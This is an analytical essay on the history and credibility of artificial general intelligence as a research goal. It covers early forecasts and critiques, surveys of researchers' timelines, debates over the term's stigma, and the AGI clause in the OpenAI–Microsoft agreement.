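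The target for 2001 was worded somewhat loosely, but Cyc missed it too. Nobody claimed that Cyc had human-level breadth and depth, and Lenat's remark about the threshold of success implies that it didn't.

When a promise is clear, people can also measure how wrong it was. Herbert Simon once predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took about 40, roughly four times as long as he predicted. No one can measure the error in a promise about 30 per cent of consensus reality in this way.

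Goertzel also made a fairly accurate forecast in a 2007 talk, when he said that the AI community would see a "renaissance" of research on general or human-level intelligence within five to 15 years, so between 2012 and 2022. He thought one exciting announcement of a moderate breakthrough would be enough to make people "jump all over it". By 2022 DeepMind and OpenAI were openly pursuing AGI with large budgets, and the release of ChatGPT that November set off a rush much like the one he had described. "Renaissance" is vague, but the growth was large enough to fit almost any reading of the word. He was more accurate about the field than about his own project, since the breakthrough came from large neural networks instead of a design like Novamente. He and Pennachin had allowed for that in their book, where they wrote that AGI might come from methods "totally unrelated" to the ones it described.

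### Kassan's attack

Besides complaining about missed dates, Kassan argued that each main approach to human-level AI faced problems it could not overcome, and he subtitled his article "The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence". His charges against Cyc are specific, and Lenat and Guha's own summary of their midterm report supports his reading of Cyc's timetable, but his case against neural networks is much weaker.

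Part of it rests on a sum. Kassan imagines a network with three layers of 64 artificial neurons. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the neurons in the last layer also connect to one another. He says that this gives at most about 17 million connections. The right way to count is:

1. Between the first layer and the second there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections.
2. Between the second and the third there are another 4,096.
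3. Within the last layer, 64 neurons form 2,016 pairs.
4. The total is 10,208, or 12,224 if each pair needs a connection in both directions.

Seventeen million is about 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, so he seems to have multiplied the layer sizes together when he should have added up the links between layers.

The mistake weakens his own argument. He estimated that the human cortex has a thousand trillion connections and that each would take at least 10,000 numbers to describe. Dividing the product by 17 million gives about 600 billion, and he said the cortex was that many times more complicated than "any artificial neural network yet devised". With the correct count, the ratio for his small network would be more than a thousand times larger. But he had no good reason to treat that network as an upper limit. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998 for reading handwritten digits, took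 in images of 1,024 pixels and had roughly 340,000 connections.

Kassan also argued that a program with just one line of code for each connection in the cortex would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and that large software projects usually fail. His division is correct. He admitted that the program might be fairly simple, with all of the complexity in the data, but he thought the distinction unimportant. It turned out to be very important, because the engineers behind today's language models write a comparatively short program and training sets the billions of numbers it uses, so nobody has to write or check them one at a time.

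Kassan's examples from language have also dated. He borrowed from Terry Winograd a pair of sentences about a committee that denied a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". Readers know at once that "they" means the group in the first and the committee in the second. Kassan argued that a program would need a potentially unlimited store of knowledge about committees and marches to do the same. He was probably right that programs need something like this, but language models acquired enough of that knowledge from text and now handle such sentences routinely. Cyc's builders, who also thought programs needed such knowledge, were wrong about where it would come from, while Kassan wrongly concluded that programs could not get it at all.

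He thought it impossible to test a neural network because even an 8 × 8 grid of black and white squares has more than 18 billion billion possible patterns. But people test word processors, and eight typed characters, at eight bits each, have just as many possible combinations. His point about repair is more serious. An engineer can look for the faulty line when a conventional program goes wrong, but a network's behaviour comes from all its connections at once. Researchers have learned to change what networks do by further training, but it is still hard to find out why a network did something and to be sure that a correction has worked everywhere.

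Kassan was also partly right about hardware. He wrote that even unlimited computing power would be no use, "because there aren't any programs". That was fair for Cyc and Cog, which would not have become general intelligences on faster machines, but only half true for neural networks. Backpropagation, the main method for training them, was already 20 years old, and it made good use of the extra power once researchers had better designs and vastly more data.

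He compared AI unfavourably with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew, there were jets and international airlines, but after 50 years AI had only "promises and failures". This comparison counts aviation's fifty years from a working aeroplane but AI's from a proposal for a summer workshop. People had been building gliders for at least half a century before 1903, and someone writing in 1902 could have made an equally discouraging list of promises and failures.

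Kassan ended by calling human-level AI a mirage that recedes as researchers approach it. Machines now hold conversations on almost any subject, write complex software and complete professional projects to a human standard, so his conclusion that the quest was futile no longer holds. This does not vindicate the projects he attacked, because he could still have been right that none of them was about to reach human-level AI.

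### What the Dartmouth audience voted for

Forecasts have the same problem as promises, because people's answers depend on what they think they are forecasting. AI@50, the conference held at Dartmouth College from 13 to 15 July 2006 for AI's fiftieth anniversary, is a good example. The organisers gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked 39 multiple-choice questions over the three days.

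Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers and printed three of them, all from the opening day, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The other two were when we would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, with one about the brain's basic operations (mental steps) and the other about its architecture (how it organises its control).

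| Earliest date | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence (123 answers) | Understand the brain's basic operations well enough (89 answers) | Understand its architecture well enough (110 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, or already | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |

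Only 19 per cent of those who answered expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, while nearly half thought that we would know enough about the brain to simulate human thought by then. These answers are consistent, since the knowledge could come before the machine. The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. Fifty people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 15 said that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. So at least 35 of the 50 either skipped the architecture question or thought that machines would always lack some aspect of intelligence even though we would one day understand the brain well enough to simulate thought.

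The word "every" probably explains many of the "never" answers, because a voter who doubted a single item, such as a sense of humour or falling in love, could choose "never". The wording suited an anniversary, since it closely follows the conjecture in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which the organisers also printed in the programme. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a suggestion by Luke Muehlhauser that some people may have taken the question to include consciousness. If so, they were partly answering Searle's question, although the organisers had asked about performance. Nobody asked the voters what they had in mind, so this is a guess.

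Muehlhauser also warned that many of the voters were probably students. The programme from Dartmouth College (2006), which supports some caution about who voted, lists about 40 speakers and 25 young researchers funded to attend by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Even if all of them voted, more than 50 of the 123 answers came from other people in the hall.

The day after this vote, Kurzweil gave a talk called "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century". Many attendees disagreed with him. But his claim was about passing as human in conversation, so someone who had voted "never" could have accepted it without changing their mind. The surviving members of the 1956 group were also divided. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would by then plan better and have something like feelings, but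 would not have reached the human level.

### What the AGI researchers expected

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked different questions of people at AGI-09, the AGI community's conference in Washington. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, doing as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond humans altogether (*How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011). Twenty-one people answered. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010) reports that 11 were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the rest worked in companies or independent research groups. One was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

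The respondents' median dates for AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Their median dates for a 50 per cent chance of reaching the other milestones were 2030 for third-grade performance and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

These people had chosen to attend a conference about building AGI, so they were likely to be more optimistic than AI researchers in general, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out. They also gave their answers on paper and not anonymously, to a team that included one of the community's founders. Someone with serious doubts might have hesitated to write them down. On the other hand, most said that an enormous increase in funding would make little difference, and as likely recipients of the money they had no selfish reason to say that. (Because of a misprint, some of them were imagining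 $1 billion and others $100 billion a year.)

They disagreed about the order of the milestones, which shows how differently they understood them. Everyone agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. But one person thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide the ways it is better than a person. Another thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through progress in language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Language models have since passed far harder exams, and people still argue about whether that objection applies to them.

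Even "Turing test" was ambiguous. When some respondents asked which version the survey meant, the organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by changing the subject and making jokes. Respondents who did not ask may have had the five-minute version in mind. Keeping up a conversation with a suspicious expert for an hour is much harder, so the median of 2040 may combine forecasts of two quite different events.

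Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results agreed "in broad terms" with the Dartmouth poll. This is hard to accept, since 82 per cent of the Dartmouth answers were "more than 50 years" or "never". They also described that poll as having seven questions and a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, but the organisers' records show 39 questions, and the number of voters suggests a more mixed audience. Their claim that early dates were no longer a fringe belief was better supported, since a minority is enough to establish it. They cited a 2007 online poll by Bruce Klein, Goertzel's colleague at Novamente, in which most of the 888 respondents expected AI to surpass the human level within 50 years. But people who answer a futurist's online poll about AI are, if anything, less typical than people who attend an AGI conference.

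The Dartmouth and AGI-09 surveys differed in their questions at least as much as in their respondents, so the respondents alone may not explain the different results. The Dartmouth audience had to pick the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of intelligence, from a list in which the last dated option was "more than 50 years". The AGI researchers gave probabilities for particular achievements. A cautious person could have chosen "more than 50 years" at Dartmouth and still given the Turing test an even chance of being passed by 2040.

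Müller and Bostrom tried to remove some of these problems in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because people associated them with particular groups and opinions. They also avoided "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They made up the term "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a "typical human", which is close to Nilsson's employment test. One expert still replied that he or she did not know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

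When asked the same question, the groups gave fairly similar answers. The median date for an even chance was 2040 among people who had attended an AGI conference and 2050 among the most cited authors in AI. Only 29 of the 100 top authors replied, and those who thought the question silly may well have ignored it, so the true gap could be larger. Later surveys with many more respondents suggest that wording can make a bigger difference than which group is asked. AI Impacts reports that when a 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers about human-level AI in two ways, the median date for an even chance was at least 2056 with one wording and at least 2106 with the other.

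## How the words affected the field's credibility

People who worked on general intelligence in the 2000s complained that other scientists did not take the subject seriously. The names they used may have made this worse, because people associated them with futurism, claims about consciousness and earlier failures. But most researchers had left the subject before anyone called it AGI, and large companies later adopted the goal under the same name, so the name was probably not the main cause of the subject's poor reputation.

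### Researchers who avoided "artificial intelligence"

John Markoff reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that, at AI's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". He was describing the past, and his article was headlined "Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People", so the stigma may already have been fading.

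Many AI researchers called their work by other names, such as machine learning, informatics, knowledge-based systems and computational intelligence. Some chose these names because they helped with funding. But someone improving statistical methods for sorting e-mail might say "machine learning" because it described the work better. Only the funding motive is evidence of a stigma, and the name alone does not show which motive a researcher had.

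Investors had similar doubts about much more specific terms. In June 2007 The Economist quoted Alex Castro as saying that "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had failed to live up to their promises. A year earlier, the Pittsburgh Business Times reported that some people thought the word "robotics" made it harder for a company to raise money. "Voice recognition" is a very clear term and doesn't refer to minds. If it put investors off as much as "AI" did, they were probably reacting more to disappointing products than to vague wording.

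Dropping the label also made AI's record look worse than it was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2006 that people stop calling a technique AI once it becomes useful and common enough. Failed techniques are still called AI, so anyone who judges the field by the techniques that carry its name will see mostly failures. At about the same time, Rodney Brooks complained of a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when people had it around them every second of the day. Researchers who dropped the label to protect their own work left those who kept it with fewer successes to point to.

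### The reputation of work on general intelligence

Researchers who openly wanted to build a machine with general intelligence had a bigger credibility problem. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if building AGI were like building a perpetual motion machine. They replied that physical laws strongly imply perpetual motion is impossible, whereas AGI appears possible according to all known science. This is a good answer to anyone who thought AGI physically impossible, especially since human brains are physical systems with a fair amount of general intelligence.

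But some sceptics may have been thinking of another similarity, that people who design perpetual motion machines are also known for being very confident without a working machine to show. An argument from physics does not answer that comparison, and only a working system could have refuted it.

The biographical article *Shane Legg* quotes a harsher remark from an unnamed speaker, that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "would put you on the lunatic fringe". Goertzel may have been right that academics hid some of their interest in AGI from colleagues, but this belief was also convenient for him because it let him count some of their silence as support.

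Some evidence comes from outside the AGI community. Nils Nilsson complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard them say that AI had made solid progress and should not risk losing its respectability. He thought this had led to more work on "weak AI" (aids to human thought) and less on "strong AI" (attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence). He was using Searle's labels for two kinds of research. Bostrom quoted the passage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in an extract that Santilli reprints, and added that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston had expressed similar feelings. These were some of the most eminent people in AI, and their standing did not depend on the AGI community. But they wanted the field to return to its original goal, and Nilsson was reporting what he had heard others say.

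Other established researchers objected to the goal itself. According to Nilsson (2010), Pat Hayes and Ken Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida rejected human-level AI as a research aim. They pointed out that programs already outperformed people in many areas and that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds. They also wrote that "there is no shortage of humans" and that we already have well-proven ways of making more. A better name would not have satisfied them, because they objected to the goal even under its most respectable name, "human-level AI". Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, advised his colleagues in an essay titled "'Strong AI': An Adolescent Disorder" to forget their differences and keep doing interesting things.

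AI researchers were probably more often indifferent to AGI than hostile to it. Russell and Norvig wrote that most researchers in the field didn't care about the strong AI hypothesis, and many may have felt the same way about AGI. This is hard to document, because people rarely publish articles about subjects they ignore.

### How a name could do damage

A name could associate researchers with ideas that their colleagues found embarrassing. In futurist writing, the "singularity" is a point at which machines more intelligent than people make technological progress unimaginably fast. Nilsson thought some of Kurzweil's predictions about it seemed "rather outlandish" and wrote that the whole idea had provoked "much derision". He then introduced AGI through Ben Goertzel, who was research director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) and chair of the Artificial General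 Intelligence Research Institute. Nilsson thought AGI meant roughly what he called human-level AI, but a reader who found the singularity silly could easily have dismissed AGI too. The association came as much from people and organisations as from words, since Goertzel would still have worked for the Singularity Institute if he had given his subject another name.

"Strong AI" also had the disadvantage of suggesting a claim about minds. A reviewer who thought a proposal promised a conscious machine could reject it on philosophical grounds, even if the engineering was sound. The term "AGI" did not suggest this, but Pennachin and Goertzel partly undid that advantage by describing an AGI as software with its own worries and feelings.

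Ambitious language also reminded people of earlier projects that had used it. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could hold conversations, interpret pictures and reason like people. Ten years later the project had not met these goals. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it had failed because it had no theory of mind. They complained that much of the field had wrongly concluded that trying to put all the pieces of intelligence together was a mistake.

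Finally, a name could offend the people whose support its users needed. Goertzel had avoided "Real AI" and "weak AI" for this reason, and "narrow AI" is more polite. But he and Pennachin also wrote that AGI "rather than narrow AI" was "properly the primary focus" of AI research. The politer term would not have made this claim much more welcome to most AI researchers, including many who reviewed papers and grant applications, because they would have taken it to mean they were working on the wrong thing.

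### Was the name to blame?

Goertzel called terminology "a pretty boring issue" but thought that in practice it mattered more than it should. He blamed the shortage of research on the difficulty of the problem, not on terminology. In 2007 he said there was "distressingly little" work on practical general systems because such work was harder than narrow AI and mathematically harder than the theory of totally general intelligence. He and Pennachin had also written that few researchers still worked directly on AGI because it had proved so difficult.

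Missed forecasts, a lack of results and sponsors' preference for measurable tasks could all have given the subject a bad reputation, regardless of its name. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The name | Reviewers rate the same proposal lower when it has a different title |
| Missed forecasts | Sponsors lose confidence after a deadline passes, even in teams that used plain language |
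| Lack of results | A team gains respect after a striking success without changing its vocabulary |
| Preference for measurable tasks | Sponsors reject plainly worded general projects but fund ambitious ones with a specific application |

Reviewers' old reports on rejected AGI proposals would be especially useful, because they would show whether the reviewers objected to the language, the plan or the lack of a working system. Without these reports, the evidence is mostly individual cases.

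The timing suggests that the name "AGI" did not start the field's move from general programs to specialised ones. Nilsson described that move as having already happened in 1995, about seven years before Goertzel and his colleagues chose the name. The name could still have made it harder for work on general programs to recover.

Comparing the reception of "AGI" with that of "human-level AI" is of limited help in judging the effect of the words, because the supporters of human-level AI included some of the most respected people in the field, who could probably have got a special issue of a journal under almost any title. Newspapers clearly cared about the speaker's reputation. Kassan writes that they reported Jeff Hawkins's plan to achieve human-level AI so widely because inventing the PalmPilot had made him rich and respected.

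Andrew Ng's group at Stanford used language nearly as blunt as "Real AI" when it wrote that its robot, STAIR, would drive research "towards true integrated AI". The group contrasted this with a 30-year trend of working on fragmented subfields. They trained STAIR on pictures of ordinary objects such as mugs and staplers, then gave it objects it had not seen before, including keys, screwdrivers and rolls of duct tape. According to Nilsson, STAIR succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time in lifting these about a foot and holding them for 30 seconds. Nilsson treated the project as an important step towards general-purpose robots. Ng's position as a Stanford professor surely helped, but the case suggests that ambitious language did little harm to a project at a good institution with a working machine.

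Sponsors were often reluctant even when researchers used plain language. When Nilsson proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, they would sometimes ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" They were seldom satisfied when he said that it was supposed to be general-purpose. They had particular problems to solve, and the phrase has no connection with futurism or consciousness, so the wording probably wasn't what put them off.

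In the 2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did pay for much broader work. It wanted systems that could reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprises, which sounds a lot like AGI. But it called them "cognitive systems" and gave researchers a common application, a personal assistant that learns. One resulting project, CALO, had over thirty participants from American universities and companies. This fits the idea that sponsors will support general research if it has a definite task, but DARPA also used a different name, so the wording may also have mattered.

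There is stronger evidence that disappointed expectations did damage. Menzies compared the AI boom of the 1980s to the dot-com boom and said both had involved unrealistic expectations. The roboticist Hans Moravec said expectations had grown in an earlier period because researchers who had promised DARPA more than they delivered felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

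Loose wording can contribute to funders' disappointment. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, DARPA's managers believed that a team working on speech understanding had promised a system that would respond to a pilot's spoken commands. The team's system could recognise English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The term "speech understanding" could describe both systems. A more exact description might have prevented the disappointment, but DARPA might then not have funded the work.

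Poor results therefore probably caused most of the damage to the field's credibility, but the wording made it worse. It led sponsors to expect too much, and it spread the blame for failures to others who used the same name. A company that had wasted money on an expert system might distrust anything called AI, including an unrelated computer-vision program.

### What a loose term made possible

A shared name also helped researchers who agreed on little else. In their introduction, Pennachin and Goertzel divided approaches to AGI into eight categories, including symbolic, evolutionary and neural-network methods. Pei Wang used a form of uncertain logic that he had devised. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve specialised neural circuits and assemble them into a mind. Marcus Hutter began with a mathematical agent that needed unlimited computing power, and another contributor based his approach on three-dimensional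 simulation.

Any strict definition would have excluded somebody, as Wang's excluded Hutter's agent. By using the term "artificial general intelligence", these researchers showed that they were not interested in building specialised programs, but committed themselves to almost nothing else. That was enough for them to publish a book together and later hold a workshop and a conference.

Goertzel expected to find about 50 interested people at a mainstream conference. If they had split evenly among the eight categories, each group would have had about six people, too few to run a conference or a journal.

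The disadvantage was that AGI researchers shared a reputation. An outsider who came across one bad design under the name AGI had no quick way to tell whether the others were better. A strict definition might have helped by keeping some people out, but a hopeless design can still satisfy a definition on paper. Mainstream AI had no agreed definition either, and relied on peer review and working programs to tell good research from bad. AGI researchers could use the same methods once they had their own conference and journal.

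### Formal definitions

Some AGI researchers tried to make the subject more exact, and so more respectable. Legg and Hutter's measure gave "intelligence" a mathematical meaning. At the 2010 AGI conference, Goertzel presented a formal definition of the generality of intelligence, as distinct from its degree.

Pennachin and Goertzel described an approach to AGI that starts from mathematics. Researchers define an algorithm that provably achieves general intelligence but is far too slow to use. They then look for more practical algorithms that approximate it, and accept that these can't do everything the original could.

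This work answered the complaint that AGI researchers could not say what they were looking for. Critics could still object that they had not built it, and Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that research on completely general algorithms had not yet produced practical ones. There is little evidence of how much other scientists respected the mathematics. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis won what TIME calls a notable prize despite its futurist-sounding title, "Machine Super Intelligence", but the prize mainly reflects the opinion of the people who awarded it.

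Precise definitions also drew objections. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of a goal presented as purely technical when it depends on values. This is a fair criticism of the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, because mathematics cannot show which environments people ought to care about. But the formula makes that choice explicit, so others can disagree with it.

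### AGI becomes a company goal

In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London. According to TIME, they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year, with the mission of solving intelligence by developing AGI. OpenAI made AGI the subject of its mission in its 2018 Charter. The term had once made people sound like cranks, but two of the world's leading AI companies now used it to state their official purpose.

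The meaning of "AGI" has not become much clearer since the 2000s. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as composing symphonies and developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who agreed on what every machine can do could therefore still disagree by several years about when "AGI" arrived.

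The term's vagueness cannot fully explain the poor reputation of AGI research in the 2000s, because the term later became respectable while still vague. DeepMind's history also supports the view that results mattered more than the name. The company was committed to AGI from the beginning, and its standing rose as its programs succeeded, most famously when AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. This evidence is not conclusive, because computers and neural networks were improving quickly at the same time and the whole field was becoming more respectable. The name may also have kept earlier researchers from getting money or jobs.

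The companies' success is evidence against the view that AGI was as hopeless a goal as perpetual motion, though it does not vindicate the AGI projects of the 2000s. Many sceptics in 2005 may have held the more modest view that nobody had a general system or a convincing plan for building one. They were right that nobody had such a system, and it was reasonable to doubt the plans.

Commercial success doesn't show that a field has scientific respect, because an inspiring goal can help a company attract investors and staff even if scientists think the goal is badly defined.

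### AGI as a contract term

A vague word becomes a problem when people have to decide whether a condition has been met. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil took the other side, and the bet has detailed terms for settling it. OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake when they made part of their agreement depend on AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes in what the public knew about the terms:

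- July 2019: OpenAI says that it will license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is the one based on economically valuable work.
- December 2024: The Information reports that, under an agreement from 2023, OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors are entitled, about $100 billion.
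- October 2025: The companies announce that an independent panel of experts will have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods will last until the panel does so or through 2030, whichever comes first.
- February 2026: They say that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI has achieved it remain the same.
- April 2026: They announce new terms that do not mention AGI.

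The profit test was more definite than the Charter's definition, but it measured earnings rather than ability. A company might make $100 billion from a search engine with advertisements, which nobody would call AGI. If OpenAI built a machine that could do every human job and gave it away, it might make nothing. The test suited the contract in one respect, since it tied the end of Microsoft's rights to the amount investors could receive.

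The expert panel revived the disagreement about definitions. If Wang, Voss and Legg had been on it, they could have examined the same machine, agreed about everything it did and still reached different verdicts, so the result might have depended mainly on who chose the experts.

Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and notes that The Verge agreed. The announcement does not say so directly, but the inference is reasonable, because fixed dates now set the limits that a declaration of AGI used to set. OpenAI said it made the change for simplicity and certainty and did not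 mention the difficulty of defining AGI, though it is much easier to agree on a date than on whether AGI has arrived.

### Should researchers give up the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors think that the AI research community should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal". They argue that talk of AGI worsens six problems, which they call traps:

- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
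- Supercharging Bad Science: researchers with a vague goal do not specify what would count against their claims, so they can interpret many different results as support.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: they present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal Lottery: they adopt goals because of luck or financial incentives, without good scientific or social reasons.
- Generality Debt: they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it should do.
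- Normalized Exclusion: they leave out other disciplines and the communities that AI will affect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, with a larger role for outsiders in choosing them. They think disagreements about other contested concepts, such as privacy and fairness, can be useful if people recognise them as disagreements about values. Computer scientists, for example, have incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness.

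In the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the meaning of "AGI" depended first on profits and later on a panel's verdict, while OpenAI's Charter continued to define it by economically valuable work. Someone who knew only one of these meanings could easily have misunderstood what the companies had agreed.

The case is weaker for some of the other traps. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, and this would still be true if companies called their goal "large-scale AI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise researchers for describing a model's ability to connect objects with a wider visual context as "imagination". The name is misleading, but AI researchers were giving programs hopeful names long before AGI became fashionable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes such problems worse, and they would need to show by how much.

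The best reply is that researchers should keep the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this reply themselves. They acknowledge that Google DeepMind's proposal to rate systems by levels, much as engineers rate automated driving, may avoid some of the traps because it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they cannot rule out that other attempts will succeed.

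They still reject the reply, for three reasons. People usually want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term is also so culturally significant that defining it carefully may not prevent hype. And they think technology should aim to benefit people, and that researchers can forget this aim when they concentrate on the machine.

The first reason counts against making AGI the only goal, but not against pursuing it alongside others. The second is plausible, and how journalists and companies use the term supports it to some extent, although nobody has shown that replacing the term would reduce the hype. The third does not solve the problem of vagueness. Nearly everyone supports "benefiting human beings", partly because people can interpret it differently, so it could easily produce another illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues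 offer it only as a fallback for people who insist on a unifying goal. Their recommendation of several specific goals is more convincing.

That recommendation would have had a different effect in the 2000s. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against neglecting unpopular ideas, citing the decades in which many researchers ignored the neural-network methods now known as deep learning. AGI was also unpopular in the 2000s, and a field that followed their advice about variety would have given AGI's supporters more money and attention, provided those supporters said more exactly what they were trying to build.
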